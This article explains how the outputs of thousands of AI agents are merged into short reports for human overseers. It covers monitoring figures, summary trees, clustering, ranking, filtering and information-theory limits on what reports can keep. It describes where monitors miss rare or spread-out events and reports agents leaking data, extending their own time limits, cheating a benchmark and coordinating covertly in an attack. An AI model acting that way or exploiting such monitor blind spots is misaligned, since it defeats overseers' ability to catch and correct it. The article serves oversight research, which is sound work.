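# Merging the outputs of many AI systems for human oversight

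## Why can people not read everything that many AI systems produce, and what do they need instead?

In the oversight of AI systems, merging means combining the outputs of several systems into one shorter report. Organisations do this because they run more AI agents than anyone can follow by reading. An AI agent is a program that takes a goal from a user, divides it into steps and carries them out with tools, such as by running code, editing files, opening websites or sending messages. Agents are usually built around a large language model, which is software trained on large amounts of text to generate text. Nearly every step an agent takes produces text. The overseer is the person who receives part of that text, or a summary of it, and must decide whether the agents may continue, need correcting or must be stopped.

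Anthropic, the company that makes the Claude models, published figures on its own agents in September 2026. About 30,000 of them were doing research and engineering at any one time in August on its most-used internal platform, according to Mint's *AI's role in building AI surging?*, and the company's monitoring programs analysed more than a billion of their decisions that month. One program checked every action before the agent carried it out and blocked about one in 47,000, or some 21,000 in the month. A second program later reviewed the transcripts (written records of the agents' runs) and flagged roughly 100,000 a week for further automated review. About 50 of those a week, or one in 2,000, went to people. Infobae's *Anthropic plantea tres mediciones para saber qué tan rápido avanza la IA* (2026) puts the share that the second program flags at one or two per 1,000, so if both accounts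 count transcripts, people received about one in every one or two million. The company's own figures measure how much was filtered out, but not whether the 50 transcripts that reached people were the right ones.

Suppose that 1,000 agents each write 10,000 words a day, or 10 million words in total. At 250 words a minute, a person would need about 670 hours to read one day's output. More than 80 people would have to read for eight hours a day to keep up. The 10,000 words are an assumption, but a reasonable one. *The Oversight Fallacy* (Passi and Singh, 2026), a primer from the research institute Data & Society, describes a system of five cooperating agents that were asked which two US cities where presidents were born lie farthest apart from west to east. The agents exchanged 90 messages, and the log ran to 7,230 words, which would take about half an hour to read. At that rate, each agent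 would average 10,000 words after about seven questions.

Hiring the 80 readers would not solve the problem, because each would know only an eightieth of what happened and somebody would still have to merge their findings.

People also stop reading carefully well before they run out of time. Dhanorkar, Passi and Vorvoreanu (2026), in *Human oversight of agentic systems in practice*, interviewed 17 experienced software developers in July and August 2025 about how they supervise coding agents. The developers rarely watched an agent while it worked, and they took shortcuts when they reviewed its work afterwards. They skimmed, treated the agent's plan as a true account of what it had done, took passing tests as proof that the code was correct, and trusted the agent on subjects they did not know. Every correction added to the reviewing, because an agent told to fix one fault might change code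 elsewhere, so the developer had to check everything again. Twelve of the 17 worked at one large company, and most gave their agents small tasks, so the sample does not represent the whole profession. But these were heavy users with good resources, and their agents already produced more than they were willing to read.

Asking a person to approve each action does not help much either. *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* (Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi, 2026) describes "approval fatigue", in which users who face one request after another stop paying attention to what they approve. According to The Decoder's *AI agents are thriving in software development but barely exist anywhere else*, Anthropic has argued that requiring approval for every action adds friction without necessarily improving safety. Anthropic sells agents and so has an interest in that conclusion, but Mitchell and colleagues,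 who have no such interest and harshly criticize how the industry treats overseers, report the same effect.

### Terms and a worked example

An AI system's raw output is its answers, actions, messages and written reasoning before anyone or anything condenses them. When there is too much raw output for one summary, a merging tree condenses it in stages. Programs merge small groups of outputs into reports, other programs merge those reports, and so on up to the overseer. Each point where several reports are merged into one is a merge node. A merge node's fan-in is the number of reports it receives, and the tree's depth is the number of merging steps between the raw output and the overseer.

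With 1,000 agents, a fan-in of 10 and a depth of 3, the first level has 100 merge nodes, each condensing the output of ten agents. Ten nodes at the second level condense those 100 reports, and a single node at the top condenses the resulting ten into the report that the overseer reads. The overseer can read a 1,000-word report in four minutes, but a report of that length has room for an average of only one word per agent.

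On the day in question, most of the agents did ordinary work. In the one severe case, an agent sent confidential data to an outside server. About 40 others behaved oddly in the same minor way, raising a time limit set for them when a job ran over. Passi and Singh recount an earlier case in which Sakana AI, while testing an automated researcher called The AI Scientist, found it editing its own code to extend a time limit when it should have made the experiment run faster.

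Two more terms describe how well a merging tree, or any node in it, works. Recall is the share of cases worth reporting that get reported. If 30 of the 40 agents with the oddity show up in the final report, recall for the oddity is 75 percent. For the data leak, recall can only be 100 percent or zero. A false alarm is a report of something that wasn't worth reporting, such as a data transfer that somebody had authorised. Passing everything upward gives perfect recall, but it shortens nothing and leaves the overseer with the original 670 hours of reading.

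### What an overseer decides

What a report can safely leave out depends on what the overseer can do with it. Overseers mostly decide whether to let the agents run, investigate, correct them, or stop them. The lists in the literature are longer but cover much the same decisions. Under the European Union's AI Act, as Mitchell and colleagues summarize it, overseers should be able to watch for anomalies, interpret outputs, intervene, and reverse, override or disregard what a system has produced. Passi and Singh count pausing, redirecting, revising, rolling back and shutting down as forms of intervention, and they insist that none of these is much use alone, because somebody who cannot see what an agent has been doing will not know when to pause it.

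Decision-relevant information is the part of the raw output that could change which of the four decisions the overseer makes. In the example, the overseer needs to stop one agent immediately because of the data leak and find out what was leaked. The overseer also needs to correct the cause of the raised time limits, which is probably something that all 40 agents share. The rest of the 10 million words supports letting the agents run, and the overseer can skip nearly all of it.

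Overseers also need reports early enough to intervene. *Regulating AI Agents* (2026), a legal analysis, points out that emergency kill-switches and rollbacks might not work for agents, since some of their actions are irreversible. A report that arrives too late for intervention, even an accurate one, loses most of its value to the overseer, though it still helps to prevent a repeat.

### Six needs

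From these decisions one can derive a working list of what a merged report, or the system around it, should give the overseer:

1. how common a behaviour is;
2. rare events that are severe;
3. patterns visible only across several systems;
4. disagreement and uncertainty;
5. provenance, a record that leads from a statement in the report back to the raw outputs behind it;
6. what nobody and nothing checked.

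The list is inferred from studies of people who oversaw one agent or a handful, not a thousand. Needs also vary with the person and the work, according to Passi and Singh. An expert on a high-stakes task may want detailed records of each action, while a novice is better off with alerts and plain summaries. This variation affects how much weight each item deserves, but it seems unlikely to rule any of them out.

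Overseers need to know how often a behavior occurs, because correcting one agent is a different job from correcting a habit. If 40 agents in 1,000 raise their own time limits, the likely cause is the model or the standing instructions, whereas a single case would point to the particular task. In a computational biology laboratory that Passi and Singh observed, researchers testing coding agents cared whether an agent could succeed repeatedly under the same prompt, since one success shows only that it can sometimes succeed. A developer told Dhanorkar and colleagues that knowing what an agent almost always gets right, and what it tends to get wrong, helps in deciding how to guide it. An overseer of 1,000 agents cannot build up that knowledge by hand and needs a count with a denominator, such as "one in 47,000" rather than "some agents", to inform decisions.

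A rate is close to useless for the data leak, because one case in 1,000 disappears from any description of typical behaviour, yet the overseer would act on it first. Mitchell and colleagues list events of this kind, including agents that silently delete files, leak private data or make unauthorised payments. Better agents do not remove the problem, and Passi and Singh argue that highly reliable agents can be harder to oversee than unreliable ones, because people grow complacent and failures are harder to notice. These are reasons for escalation, which means sending an item directly to a person instead of merging it with others.

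Some patterns are visible only across many agents' reports, as the 40 raised time limits show. If those 40 agents are scattered at random over the 100 groups of ten, on average 66 groups contain none of them, 28 contain exactly one, and 6 contain two or more. Almost every first-level merge node therefore receives either no instance or a single one, which a competent summariser could reasonably drop as trivial. If summarisers do so, the pattern is lost before any node has enough reports to count it. Other patterns appear only in how agents interact. Mitchell and colleagues describe failures in which one agent does not pass on information that another needs, or does not ask for it, and each agent's own record may look unremarkable. Agents can also communicate in ways nobody planned, as investigators found with about 1,200 OpenAI agents in July 2026. According to Mint, Anthropic says its monitoring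 is meant to catch both immediate threats and behaviour that develops gradually across multiple agents.

A short report tends to give one answer and leave out disagreement. Suppose that six agents conclude that a software repair works and four conclude that it does not. "The repair works" is a fair summary of the majority view, but it omits the disagreement that would have made an overseer investigate. One developer whom Dhanorkar and colleagues interviewed already gives the same prompt to two different agents and has more confidence when the answers are similar, though how much confidence such agreement deserves is a harder question. An agent's tone is a poor substitute for this comparison. Another developer estimated that an agent's explanations of its reasons were wrong about 10 percent of the time, but they always sounded confident. In the workshops behind *Design Considerations for Human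 Oversight of AI* (2025), participants sketched interfaces for overseeing an AI system that grades tests. Several groups asked for certainty scores and one asked for accuracy figures, though what people ask for does not always improve their judgement.

An example from the biology laboratory shows why provenance is needed. The researchers gave an agent data from videos of fruit flies and asked it to compare how fast the flies moved with a small light on and off. The proper method is to compute an average for each fly and then average across the flies. The agent instead used a single fly to represent the whole group. That fly's speeds happened to be close to the group's true average, so the result fell within the permitted tolerance and passed. The team found the error only when it reviewed the agent's steps, and the lead researcher called the answer "numerically right but methodologically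 wrong". A merge node that received only the number could not have distinguished it from a sound result, and neither could any node above it.

Storing every log does not meet this need. Passi and Singh note that the relevant records are scattered across plans, tool calls and memory, and that users struggle to connect them to the final output. They recommend that builders let users click on part of an output to see the steps and reasoning behind it. They also warn against asking the agent afterwards why it acted as it did, because such accounts are often incomplete or wrong in ways that are hard to detect. The steps and reasoning shown to users therefore have to come from records made during the run.

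Finally, a report without alarms may mean that programs checked all 1,000 agents and found nothing, or that a monitor was switched off and 300 agents went unchecked, and the wording can be identical in both cases. Anthropic's proposed measures of oversight partly separate the two. Engadget's *Anthropic says Claude 'leads' 26 percent of its AI R&D work* describes these measures as how much agent activity is monitored, how long review takes and how often behaviour is flagged. The overseer must also know who or what did the checking, because Anthropic's coverage is 100 percent if automated checks of each action count, but tiny if only human reading does.

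Overseers are unlikely to notice a gap on their own. The developers who accepted passing tests as proof were relying on whatever the tests covered, and several admitted that the shortcut is only as good as the tests. In *Looks Fine to Me* (2026), a study with 36 participants, people's confidence stayed about the same from task to task, while their success at finding defects varied substantially.

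## How are the outputs of many AI systems merged today?

Using language models to merge text in a tree goes back to an experiment in summarising novels. OpenAI wanted to train a model on work that people find hard to grade, and it chose book summaries because a grader would normally have to read the book first. *Recursively Summarizing Books with Human Feedback* (Wu, Ouyang et al., 2021) avoided that by cutting each book into pieces. A version of GPT-3, OpenAI's language model at the time, summarised the pieces, then summarised those summaries in groups of about ten to thirteen, and repeated this until one summary of the whole book remained. Each step shortened the text by a factor of five to ten, so a tree of depth 3 could cover a book of several hundred thousand words.

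The graders compared each summary only with the text it summarized, which above the lowest level consisted of other summaries, so they never had to read the whole book. Wu and colleagues estimate that each judgement would have cost more than 50 times as much without the tree of summaries.

People had to read the books to judge the final summaries. Two people read each of 40 popular titles from 2020 and rated the summaries on a scale of one to seven. A little over 5 percent of the best model's summaries scored 6 and a little over 15 percent scored 5, but on average the model's summaries were significantly worse than the ones people wrote. Whole-book summaries also scored lower than the summaries from any single step, because errors from every level accumulated in them. A question-answering model answered questions about stories better from the summaries one level below the top than from the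 single final one (21.0 against 18.5 on a measure of overlap with the correct answers), so the last merge removed information needed to answer some of the questions.

Wu and colleagues also describe a loss of information that better summaries at each step might not prevent. Small hints of growing love or resentment may run through a whole book and together form a main theme, even though each is too minor to include in a chapter summary. The 40 raised time limits in the example of 1,000 agents can be lost in the same way.

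The model in Wu and colleagues' experiment could take in only 2,048 tokens at a time (a token is a word or part of one), while some newer models can take in a million. A merge node can therefore receive hundreds of reports instead of a dozen, and trees need fewer levels. Wu and colleagues used merging to collect training data, whereas developers now use it to watch AI systems at work. Developers merge outputs in five main ways, which they often combine.

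| Method | Input | Operation | What it passes up | Needs it serves best |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Summaries of summaries | Full records of interactions | A model condenses each record, then condenses the summaries together | A written report, sometimes with citations | Patterns across outputs; provenance, if the report has citations |
| Clustering and counting | Outputs, or short descriptions of them | A program groups similar items and counts them | Named groups with their sizes | How common a behaviour is; patterns across systems |
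| Scoring and ranking | Single outputs or actions | A program gives each item a number and sorts the list | An ordered list, of which people read the top | Unusual or severe events, if the score suits them |
| Filtering and escalation | Single actions or whole runs | A program checks each item against rules or descriptions of harm | The few items that match, in full | Rare severe events; provenance |
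| Synthesis by a lead agent | Reports from sub-agents | One agent reads the reports and writes an answer | A single answer | Patterns that the lead agent asked about |

Voting also turns many outputs into one by keeping the most common answer, but it works only when a program can compare the answers directly. With all of these methods, the overseer learns about disagreement, or about what went unchecked, only if the builder adds a way to report it.

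### Summaries of summaries

Anthropic adapted the book method for computer use, a feature from October 2024 that lets Claude operate a computer by clicking and typing. *Monitoring computer use via hierarchical summarization* (Sumers, Agarwal and colleagues, February 2025) describes how the company looks for misuse of the feature. The monitoring was mainly meant to find people who used Claude to do harm, but the merging works the same way whether the harm starts with the user or the agent.

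The lowest level summarizes one interaction, which consists of all of the model's input and output and can be hundreds of thousands of tokens of text and images. A language model reduces it to a few hundred tokens in a fixed structure that covers what the user wanted, what happened in the real world as a result, and details such as the languages used.

Hundreds of these summaries fit into one context window, the amount of text a model can take in at once. A model reads them together, usually all those from one user, and writes a usage report that breaks down what the user did, analyses possible harm and cites representative interactions. Its instructions define several tiers of harm, with examples, and the model assigns the usage to one of them. The tier determines which reports go to people. The model is also instructed to flag plainly harmful use that the definitions do not cover, and it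 did so when users tried to buy ingredients for explosives.

A human reviewer reads the usage report first. If it seems to show a violation, the reviewer then reads the cited interactions and a random sample of others, so that the case does not depend only on evidence the model selected. Anthropic can then warn or ban the user.

The usual alternative is a classifier, a program that scores each interaction for how harmful it looks. Classifiers miss click farms, which repeatedly click on advertisements to defraud the advertisers. Suppose one customer has Claude click a button 500 times to test a website, and another has it click an advertisement 500 times. No single click is harmful, and a classifier might give each of the 1,000 a score of 0.02. The two customers would then have identical lists of scores, and no average, maximum or total could tell them apart. Short summaries include details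 that the scores leave out, such as which page Claude was on and what it clicked, and a model that reads 500 of them together can recognise the pattern.

This only works if all 500 summaries reach the same merge node. If the click farm spread its clicks over 500 accounts, each usage report would describe one harmless click. Whoever builds the tree has to decide in advance which outputs to group together, and grouping them by user is a guess that patterns will show up within a single user's activity.

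Anthropic's safeguards team checked the lower-level summaries against the original interactions, some from real use and some from the company's own simulated attacks. The team judged 96 percent of the summaries accurate enough, and 98 percent complete enough, to decide about harm.

Usage reports were harder to check because they consist largely of inferences about a pattern, which can't be compared with a single original. Sumers and colleagues write that the reports proved highly reliable in practice, and they tested the harm tiers against the reviewers' verdicts. But under the procedure they describe, reviewers read the raw interactions only after a report had made them suspicious, so they would not have read those of a user whose report wrongly looked harmless. The procedure is therefore much better at measuring false alarms than missed cases.

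### Clustering and counting

Written reports are a poor way to count things, and Anthropic's usage reports mostly cover only one user each. To find patterns across users, the company has Clio (Tamkin, McCain and colleagues, 2024), a system that groups millions of conversations with Claude. Clio first extracts "facets", or attributes, from each conversation. A program can compute some of them directly, such as the number of turns. For others, a language model answers a question about the conversation, such as what task the user wanted help with. Another model then turns each answer into an embedding, a list of numbers that is similar for texts with similar meanings.

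An algorithm called k-means then sorts the embeddings into k groups. It picks k centres, assigns every embedding to the nearest one, moves each centre to the average of its members, and repeats the last two steps until the groups stop changing. For large collections, k can be many thousands. Claude reads a sample of the summaries in each group, writes a title and description for the group, and arranges the groups in a hierarchy so that an analyst can start from a few dozen broad categories and work down to narrow ones.

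Tamkin and colleagues estimate that running Clio on 100,000 conversations costs about $49, or a twentieth of a cent per conversation. To test its accuracy, they generated 19,476 conversations on known topics. Clio reconstructed the broad categories with 94 percent accuracy, compared with 5 percent for guessing. The test measured how well Clio identifies topics, but overseers are usually more interested in behaviour.

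Anthropic has also used Clio to find abuse. In one large group of conversations, users of many accounts asked Claude for search-engine keywords on the same topic. No single conversation broke the rules, but the accounts were working together, and Anthropic removed them. Clusters can also show where two checkers disagree. Tamkin and colleagues had Claude score conversations for how concerning they were, then compared each cluster's average score with how often Anthropic's safety classifiers flagged its conversations. The two measures mostly agreed, with a correlation of 0.71, and the exceptions revealed that the classifiers flagged too many requests for help with job applications and too few translations of sexually explicit text.

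How outputs are clustered depends on the question asked about each one. If someone ran Clio on the 1,000 agents and asked what task each was doing, the 40 that raised their time limits would be scattered across the clusters for different tasks. They would be grouped together only if the question was about something like how each agent dealt with obstacles.

The data leak would be even harder to find. K-means puts every item into some group, so the leak would probably end up among ordinary file transfers, and the sample given to the model that names the group might not include it. Tamkin and colleagues acknowledge that Clio is not useful for finding a single example of extreme misuse. Clio also deletes small groups to protect privacy, except when Anthropic uses it for safety work. *CLIOPATRA* (2026), a study of how private information can leak out of Clio, gives the example of deleting groups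 with fewer than 50 conversations, which would also remove all 40 time-limit cases.

Others have since applied the method to agents. *TraceDance* (2026), a system that builds tests of agent behaviour from real use, had a model write two short phrases for each of 20,000 agent sessions, one for its subject area and one for its type of task, and sorted each set of phrases into 20 clusters. When a session gets too long for the context window, the software replaces earlier material with something shorter, a step called compaction. *TraceDance* described such sessions using only the part before the first compaction, so nothing the agent did later could affect how the session was clustered.

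Outputs can be clustered without a language model reading all of them. Dar (2026), in *Taxi*, a technical report on a monitoring tool from the company Rival, argues that having one read every agent run is too expensive at scale. Taxi computes an embedding for each step of a run (each message, tool call or result), and a simple version of its clustering uses a language model only to name the groups from small samples. It also keeps the full text of every step so people can search for exact wording. A search for the command that changes a time limit could find and count the 40 cases at almost no cost, if someone thought to look and the agents all used recognisable wording. Dar concedes that old categories can misdescribe new behaviour and that Taxi still needs extra work to handle systems of several cooperating agents.

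It also matters what a program counts. *Transect* (2026), a tool for examining long agent runs, has some scanners that extract recorded facts, such as how many tokens an agent used. In others, a language model assigns labels from shortened digests. The model labels a sub-agent (an agent that another agent has started) according to what it was asked to do. A sub-agent told to survey the literature would be labeled as doing so even if it spent the whole run debugging. An overseer who read these labels as a tally of what the sub-agents did could be badly misled.

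### Scoring and ranking

Ranking leaves the outputs unchanged and only sets the order in which people read them. It is hard to know what to score them for. Zhong, Saxena and Raghunathan (2026), in *Hodoscope*, showed Claude Opus 4.6 an action in which a coding agent looked up the answer to its test problem in the project's history of changes. The model called this a routine step. It recognised the issue only after the researchers gave it a report describing it, which amounted to telling it what to look for.

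The tool Hodoscope looks for actions that are more common in one group of runs than in others, such as one model's runs compared with other models' runs on the same test. It does not try to judge whether an action is bad. A language model summarises each action, leaving out task-specific details, and the program embeds the summaries and places them on a two-dimensional map. At each point on the map, the program subtracts the average density of the other groups' actions from the density of one group's actions. To rank the actions, it converts this difference into a weight and multiplies the weight by the distance to the nearest action already on the list, so that reviewers do not see many similar actions.

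Zhong and colleagues tried this on three sets of runs with more than 63,000 actions in total. On average, the first confirmed case of cheating ranked 1st, 3rd and 4th in the three sets, whereas finding one in random order took 6, 29 and 91 actions. They also found a previously unknown flaw in Commit0, a coding benchmark, that let agents copy the original code from the project's history. After the maintainers fixed this, one model's score fell from 50.0 to 18.8 percent. Without the summaries, the first case dropped from 3rd to 31st place in one of the three sets. Raw actions tend to cluster by software project rather than by behaviour, and the same problem arises when Clio is asked about tasks.

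The method may find the first case quickly and still miss others, and Zhong and colleagues do not claim to measure recall. It also works only if the groups differ. The 40 agents that raised their time limits would stand out if they all ran on one model and the other 960 ran on another, but if every group contained the same share of them, the difference between groups would be close to zero. A single data leak could also be missed, because it would hardly change the density anywhere.

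### Filtering and escalation

Filters pass on a few items in full and drop the rest. Anthropic monitors its own agents this way, and OpenAI has a similar system for its coding agents. According to IT Brief UK, OpenAI's monitor checked tens of millions of runs in five months and raised about 1,000 moderate alerts, or at most one for every 10,000 runs. Safety and security staff reviewed the alerts, many of which came from tests in which OpenAI had deliberately provoked bad behaviour. No real run reached the highest severity level, which covers cases such as coherent scheming.

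OpenAI also reported that the monitor had flagged everything that employees reported separately. This is some evidence of good recall, but misbehaviour that employees notice is probably easier to detect than the rest, and nobody knows how many cases both the monitor and the employees missed.

A filter is the best of the five methods for the data leak. If the monitor recognises the leak, the case reaches a person with its full record, and no summariser can drop it. A filter works less well for the 40 raised time limits. Each is too minor to justify an alert, and a threshold low enough to catch them would also let through everything else that is equally minor.

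Agents can also escalate issues themselves. *Agency as a New Organizing Abstraction for Computer Science* (2026) treats supervising hundreds of agents as a problem of deciding which ones deserve attention, and calls for clear criteria for when an agent should pause and ask a person. Such criteria help when an agent is unsure what to do, but they would not have stopped the data leak if the agent thought the transfer was part of its job.

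### Synthesis by a lead agent

An agent that hands out work to other agents often merges their results too. *SPD-RAG* (Akay, Kartal and colleagues, 2026) describes a system of this kind that answers questions about collections of documents. A coordinating agent turns the question into a list of things to look for. A separate sub-agent searches each document for them and returns a report with a score for relevance and confidence, and a more capable model writes one answer from all the reports. If the reports exceed 750,000 tokens, the program first merges similar ones, repeating until they fit. The reports never exceeded that limit in the tests, so the results are for a single merge.

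The tests had 102 questions, each about a set of documents totaling 200,000 to 250,000 tokens. The system scored 58.1 out of 100 on average. A single model that received all the documents at once scored 68.0 but cost more than two and a half times as much. The gap was larger on questions about a single fact, where the model with all the text scored 86.6 and the systems that relied on searching scored between 69 and 74. Merging may not account for the whole gap, because the sub-agents ran on a cheaper model and searched their documents instead of reading them in full.

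Another problem for an overseer is that the sub-agents look for what is on the list. A sub-agent that found something alarming but irrelevant to the question would have no instruction to report it.

Investigators have also used lead agents to find out what other agents did. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) covers a July 2026 attack on Hugging Face, which hosts AI models and data, by OpenAI agents that had found a way to communicate during a test. Two employees of METR, which evaluates AI systems, and one from Redwood Research spent six days at OpenAI. They had about 1,300 transcripts, many of them millions of tokens long, and more than 70,000 messages and files the agents had exchanged. Agents running GPT-5.6 Sol, an OpenAI model, did most of the reading. These agents often managed sub-agents that had sub-agents of their own,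 and they picked out a small number of passages for the investigators to read.

The investigation used about $400,000 worth of computing, or roughly $300 per transcript. Clio's cost of a twentieth of a cent per conversation therefore doesn't indicate what it costs to read long agent runs, and Dar's objection looks reasonable. The analysis agents' merged output was also too long, at well over a thousand pages. It was often hard to understand and often did not highlight the most important findings, so the investigators had to take much of the analysis on trust, even though they found errors in it. Some of the agents in the attack had run on GPT-5.6 Sol too. Even so, METR believes a similar investigation by hand would have been completely infeasible in the time available.

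The investigators also estimated how much was missing from their material. They drew 100 messages at random and searched their transcripts for the action that had produced each one. From this they concluded that the agents in their collection were responsible for well over 95 percent of the relevant activity on the main message board. But many transcripts had gaps, so they estimated that they had a little over 90 percent of that activity.

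## How much information must a merged report lose?

A 1,000-word report on 10 million words of output must omit nearly everything, but most of what it omits would not change any decision. Information theory, the mathematical study of how much we can learn about one thing from another, helps distinguish unavoidable losses from those that depend on the design of the merging tree.

### Mutual information

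Suppose an overseer knows that exactly one of the 1,000 agents leaked data, and each agent is equally likely to be the one. The overseer's uncertainty about which agent it was is the entropy, written H(X) and measured in bits. It is the average of log₂(1/p) over all possible answers, where p is each answer's probability and each term is weighted by p. Here every p is 1/1,000, so the entropy is log₂ 1,000, or nearly 10 bits. Finding the agent would take about 10 yes-or-no questions if each one halved the number of suspects.

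Mutual information is the average amount by which a report reduces this uncertainty. For a fact X and a report Y,

I(X;Y) = H(X) − H(X|Y),

where H(X|Y) is the entropy that remains for somebody who has read Y. A report that traces the leak to one group of ten agents leaves ten suspects, or about 3.3 bits of uncertainty, so its mutual information with the leaker's identity is about 6.6 bits. Polyanskiy and Wu (2023), in the textbook *Information Theory*, define the quantity more generally, by comparing how X and Y occur together with how they would if they were independent. It is never negative, and it is zero only if the report and the fact are unrelated.

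The reduction in uncertainty is an average, and a particular report can leave a reader less certain than before. To adapt an example from Polyanskiy and Wu, suppose a system fails if it has either of two faults, each independently present with a probability of one half. The chance of failure is then 75 percent, which is 0.81 bits of uncertainty. A report that the first fault is absent lowers the chance to 50 percent and raises the uncertainty to 1 bit. A report that the first fault is present makes failure certain and lowers the uncertainty to zero. Half of the reports therefore leave the overseer less sure, but the average uncertainty after reading falls to 0.5 bits.

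### What later steps cannot restore

Let X be the raw output, Z the first report on it, and W a second report whose writer sees only Z. The data-processing inequality states that

I(X;W) ≤ I(X;Z).

If Z records that the leak came from group 37 of 100, it carries 6.6 bits about the leaker's identity. If W records only that the leak came from the fourth hundred agents, it carries 3.3 bits. Nobody who has only W can work out the group, and a more capable model at the next node would not help.

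The proof is short. Xie, in *Lecture 4*, of a university course on information theory, expands what Z and W together reveal about X in two ways:

I(X;Z) + I(X;W|Z) = I(X;W) + I(X;Z|W).

The vertical bar means "for a reader who already has". Since the writer of W saw only Z, a reader who has Z learns nothing more about X from W, and I(X;W|Z) is zero. The last term cannot be negative, so I(X;W) cannot exceed I(X;Z). That term is also the exact size of the loss, because it measures how much somebody who has read W could still learn about X from Z. In the example, the loss is 3.3 bits, the difference between "the fourth hundred" and "group 37".

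Xie also proves Fano's inequality, which shows how missing bits lead to mistakes. Anyone who tries to name the leaker from W will be wrong with probability at least (H(X) − I(X;W) − 1) / log₂ 1,000, or about 57 percent here. Even the best guess is wrong 99 percent of the time, because W leaves 100 equally likely suspects. The bound is loose, but it holds for every method of guessing.

A report's format also limits how much information it can carry, because mutual information cannot exceed the report's entropy. A dashboard with ten lights, each red, amber or green, has 59,049 possible patterns, so it can carry at most 16 bits.

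The inequality applies to all the reports that a node receives taken together, so a node can still find a pattern that no single report reveals. Suppose two agents should be using the same setting, but each picks one of two options at random. Each agent's log alone carries zero bits about whether the settings match, but the two logs together carry one bit. If a summariser that reads only one log drops the setting, no node above it can find the mismatch.

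The merged report contains less information than the raw output, but overseers can take in more of what matters from it in the time available. The inequality therefore doesn't mean that they would learn more from the raw output.

The inequality also stops applying once somebody goes back to X. Provenance is therefore very useful for its length, since a ten-bit number can identify one of 1,000 agents and lead the overseer to 10,000 words. But if the report never mentions the leak, the overseer has no link to follow and no reason to look for one.

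Steps can distort information as well as drop it. Polyanskiy and Wu show that if each step reverses a yes-or-no statement with probability δ, at most a fraction (1 − 2δ)² of the information survives each step. If the statement is equally likely to be true or false and δ is 10 percent, it carries 0.53 bits after one step and 0.20 bits after three, when it is wrong 24 percent of the time.

Redundancy can limit this kind of damage. Polyanskiy and Wu recount John von Neumann's proof that a network of unreliable parts can still compute reliably if it takes majority votes among groups of three and each part's error rate is low enough. He originally estimated that the rate must be below about 8.7 percent. His proof assumes that the parts fail independently, so three copies of the same language model may offer much less protection.

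### Reports that lose nothing relevant

A report can drop almost everything and still lose nothing that bears on a given question. Suppose the question is how likely an agent is to raise its own time limit. Call that probability θ, and assume that it is the same for every agent and that the agents act independently. The probability of any particular record in which k of the 1,000 agents do it is

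θᵏ(1 − θ)¹⁰⁰⁰⁻ᵏ.

The record affects this expression only through k. Once the overseer knows that 40 agents did it, every possible set of 40 is equally likely whatever θ is, so a list of names would add no information about θ. Statisticians call a summary like k a sufficient statistic. In terms of mutual information, a summary T is sufficient if I(θ;T) = I(θ;X), which means the data-processing inequality holds with equality. A count between 0 and 1,000 fits into ten bits, and it contains as much information about θ as the 10 million words.

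A statistic is sufficient only for a particular question under particular assumptions. If the 40 agents all run on one version of a model, θ is not the same for every agent. To correct the cause, the overseer then needs the agents' names, which the count left out.

Different questions can require different statistics. According to Polyanskiy and Wu, the average is sufficient for estimating the centre of a bell curve whose spread is known, and the largest value is sufficient for estimating the upper limit of numbers spread evenly between zero and that limit.

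Suppose a program scores each agent's behaviour for harm from 0 to 100. On Monday, all 1,000 agents score 1. On Tuesday, 900 agents score 1, 99 score 0, and one scores 100 because it sent confidential data to an outside server. The average is 1 on both days. An overseer who sees only the average learns how harmful the typical agent was, but can't tell whether any agent did something severe. The maximum distinguishes the two days, but it would be 100 whether one agent leaked data or 40 did.

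A builder who knows the questions in advance can include a statistic for each, and a few numbers take up little space. Tests of summarisers often make the task easier by revealing the question first. For example, *An Information Theoretic Perspective on Agentic System Design* (He, Narayan and colleagues, 2025) estimated the mutual information between documents and summaries that a model wrote after seeing the question.

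Overseers often don't know what to ask until they read the report. Someone who reads that 40 agents raised their time limits will want to know which agents did it, what model they ran on, and whether anyone had told them not to. Zhong and colleagues did not set out to find the flaw in Commit0, and nobody building a merged report would have included a statistic for it.

A report must contain far more information to answer questions chosen later than to answer one question chosen in advance. Reporting how many agents raised their limits takes at most ten bits. If each agent has a 4 percent chance of having done so, a report that lets the overseer check any agent chosen afterwards needs about 242 bits on average. That covers only one yes-or-no behaviour, and nobody can list all the behaviours that might turn out to matter. A summary can answer every question only if a reader could reconstruct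 the whole raw output from it.

### The shortest report for a permitted error

Overseers can usually tolerate some error, which allows shorter reports. Rate-distortion theory, which Claude Shannon founded, gives the minimum length. The builder first chooses a distortion function d, which assigns a penalty to each way the reconstruction X̂ can differ from the original X, and a limit D on the average penalty. The minimum number of bits per item is then

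R(D) = min I(X;X̂), over all reports whose average d(X,X̂) is at most D.

The theorem assumes long sequences of independent items. Compressing items together can work better than choosing which ones to keep, even when they are unrelated. Polyanskiy and Wu describe a game in which a player sees 100 random bits, may write down only 50, and must later guess all 100. Writing down half of the bits and guessing the rest gives an error rate of 25 percent. The best possible method gives about 11 percent. The player prepares a large list of 100-bit patterns in advance, chosen so that nearly every sequence is close to one of them, and writes down only the number of the nearest pattern.

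The choice of penalty matters more than the method. Suppose the report must state whether each agent leaked data, and the builder permits errors on 0.1 percent of agents. An empty report, with zero bits, meets this target because an overseer who assumes that no agent leaked data is wrong about only one in 1,000. Likewise, an empty report is 96 percent accurate about the raised time limits. Any target that averages errors and counts them all equally will allow a report to omit the rarest events first.

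The remedy is to penalise a missed leak far more than a false alarm, and the theory permits even an infinite penalty. The report must then name the leaking agent, which takes only ten bits. A 1,000-word report can hold that and the count of raised time limits many times over. If the leak is missing from the top report, the cause is more likely to be a node that did not recognise it, or a rule that dropped it, than a lack of space.

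We cannot use rate-distortion theory to calculate how short a report on real agents can be. Polyanskiy and Wu note that the classical results assume independent items and penalties that add up item by item, which they consider especially problematic for images, whose parts are strongly correlated. Agents that share a model are also correlated, and the harm from a pattern across 40 of them is not the sum of 40 small harms.

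The classical setting also lets one writer see everything before writing, whereas a merge node sees only its own inputs. Polyanskiy and Wu analyse a case closer to a merging tree. Each of m machines makes a noisy measurement of the same d unknown numbers and sends bits to a centre. For the centre's error to be of the same order as it could achieve with all the raw measurements, the machines must send on the order of m × d bits in total. They cannot reduce this total much by each reporting on only a few of the numbers.

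### Two calculations on the 1,000-agent tree

A mention of the data leak has to pass through three merging steps to reach the overseer. If each step keeps it with probability r, it reaches the overseer with probability r³, which is 86 percent when r is 0.95 and 51 percent when r is 0.8. For 95 percent of such mentions to reach the overseer, each step would have to keep more than 98 percent of those it receives.

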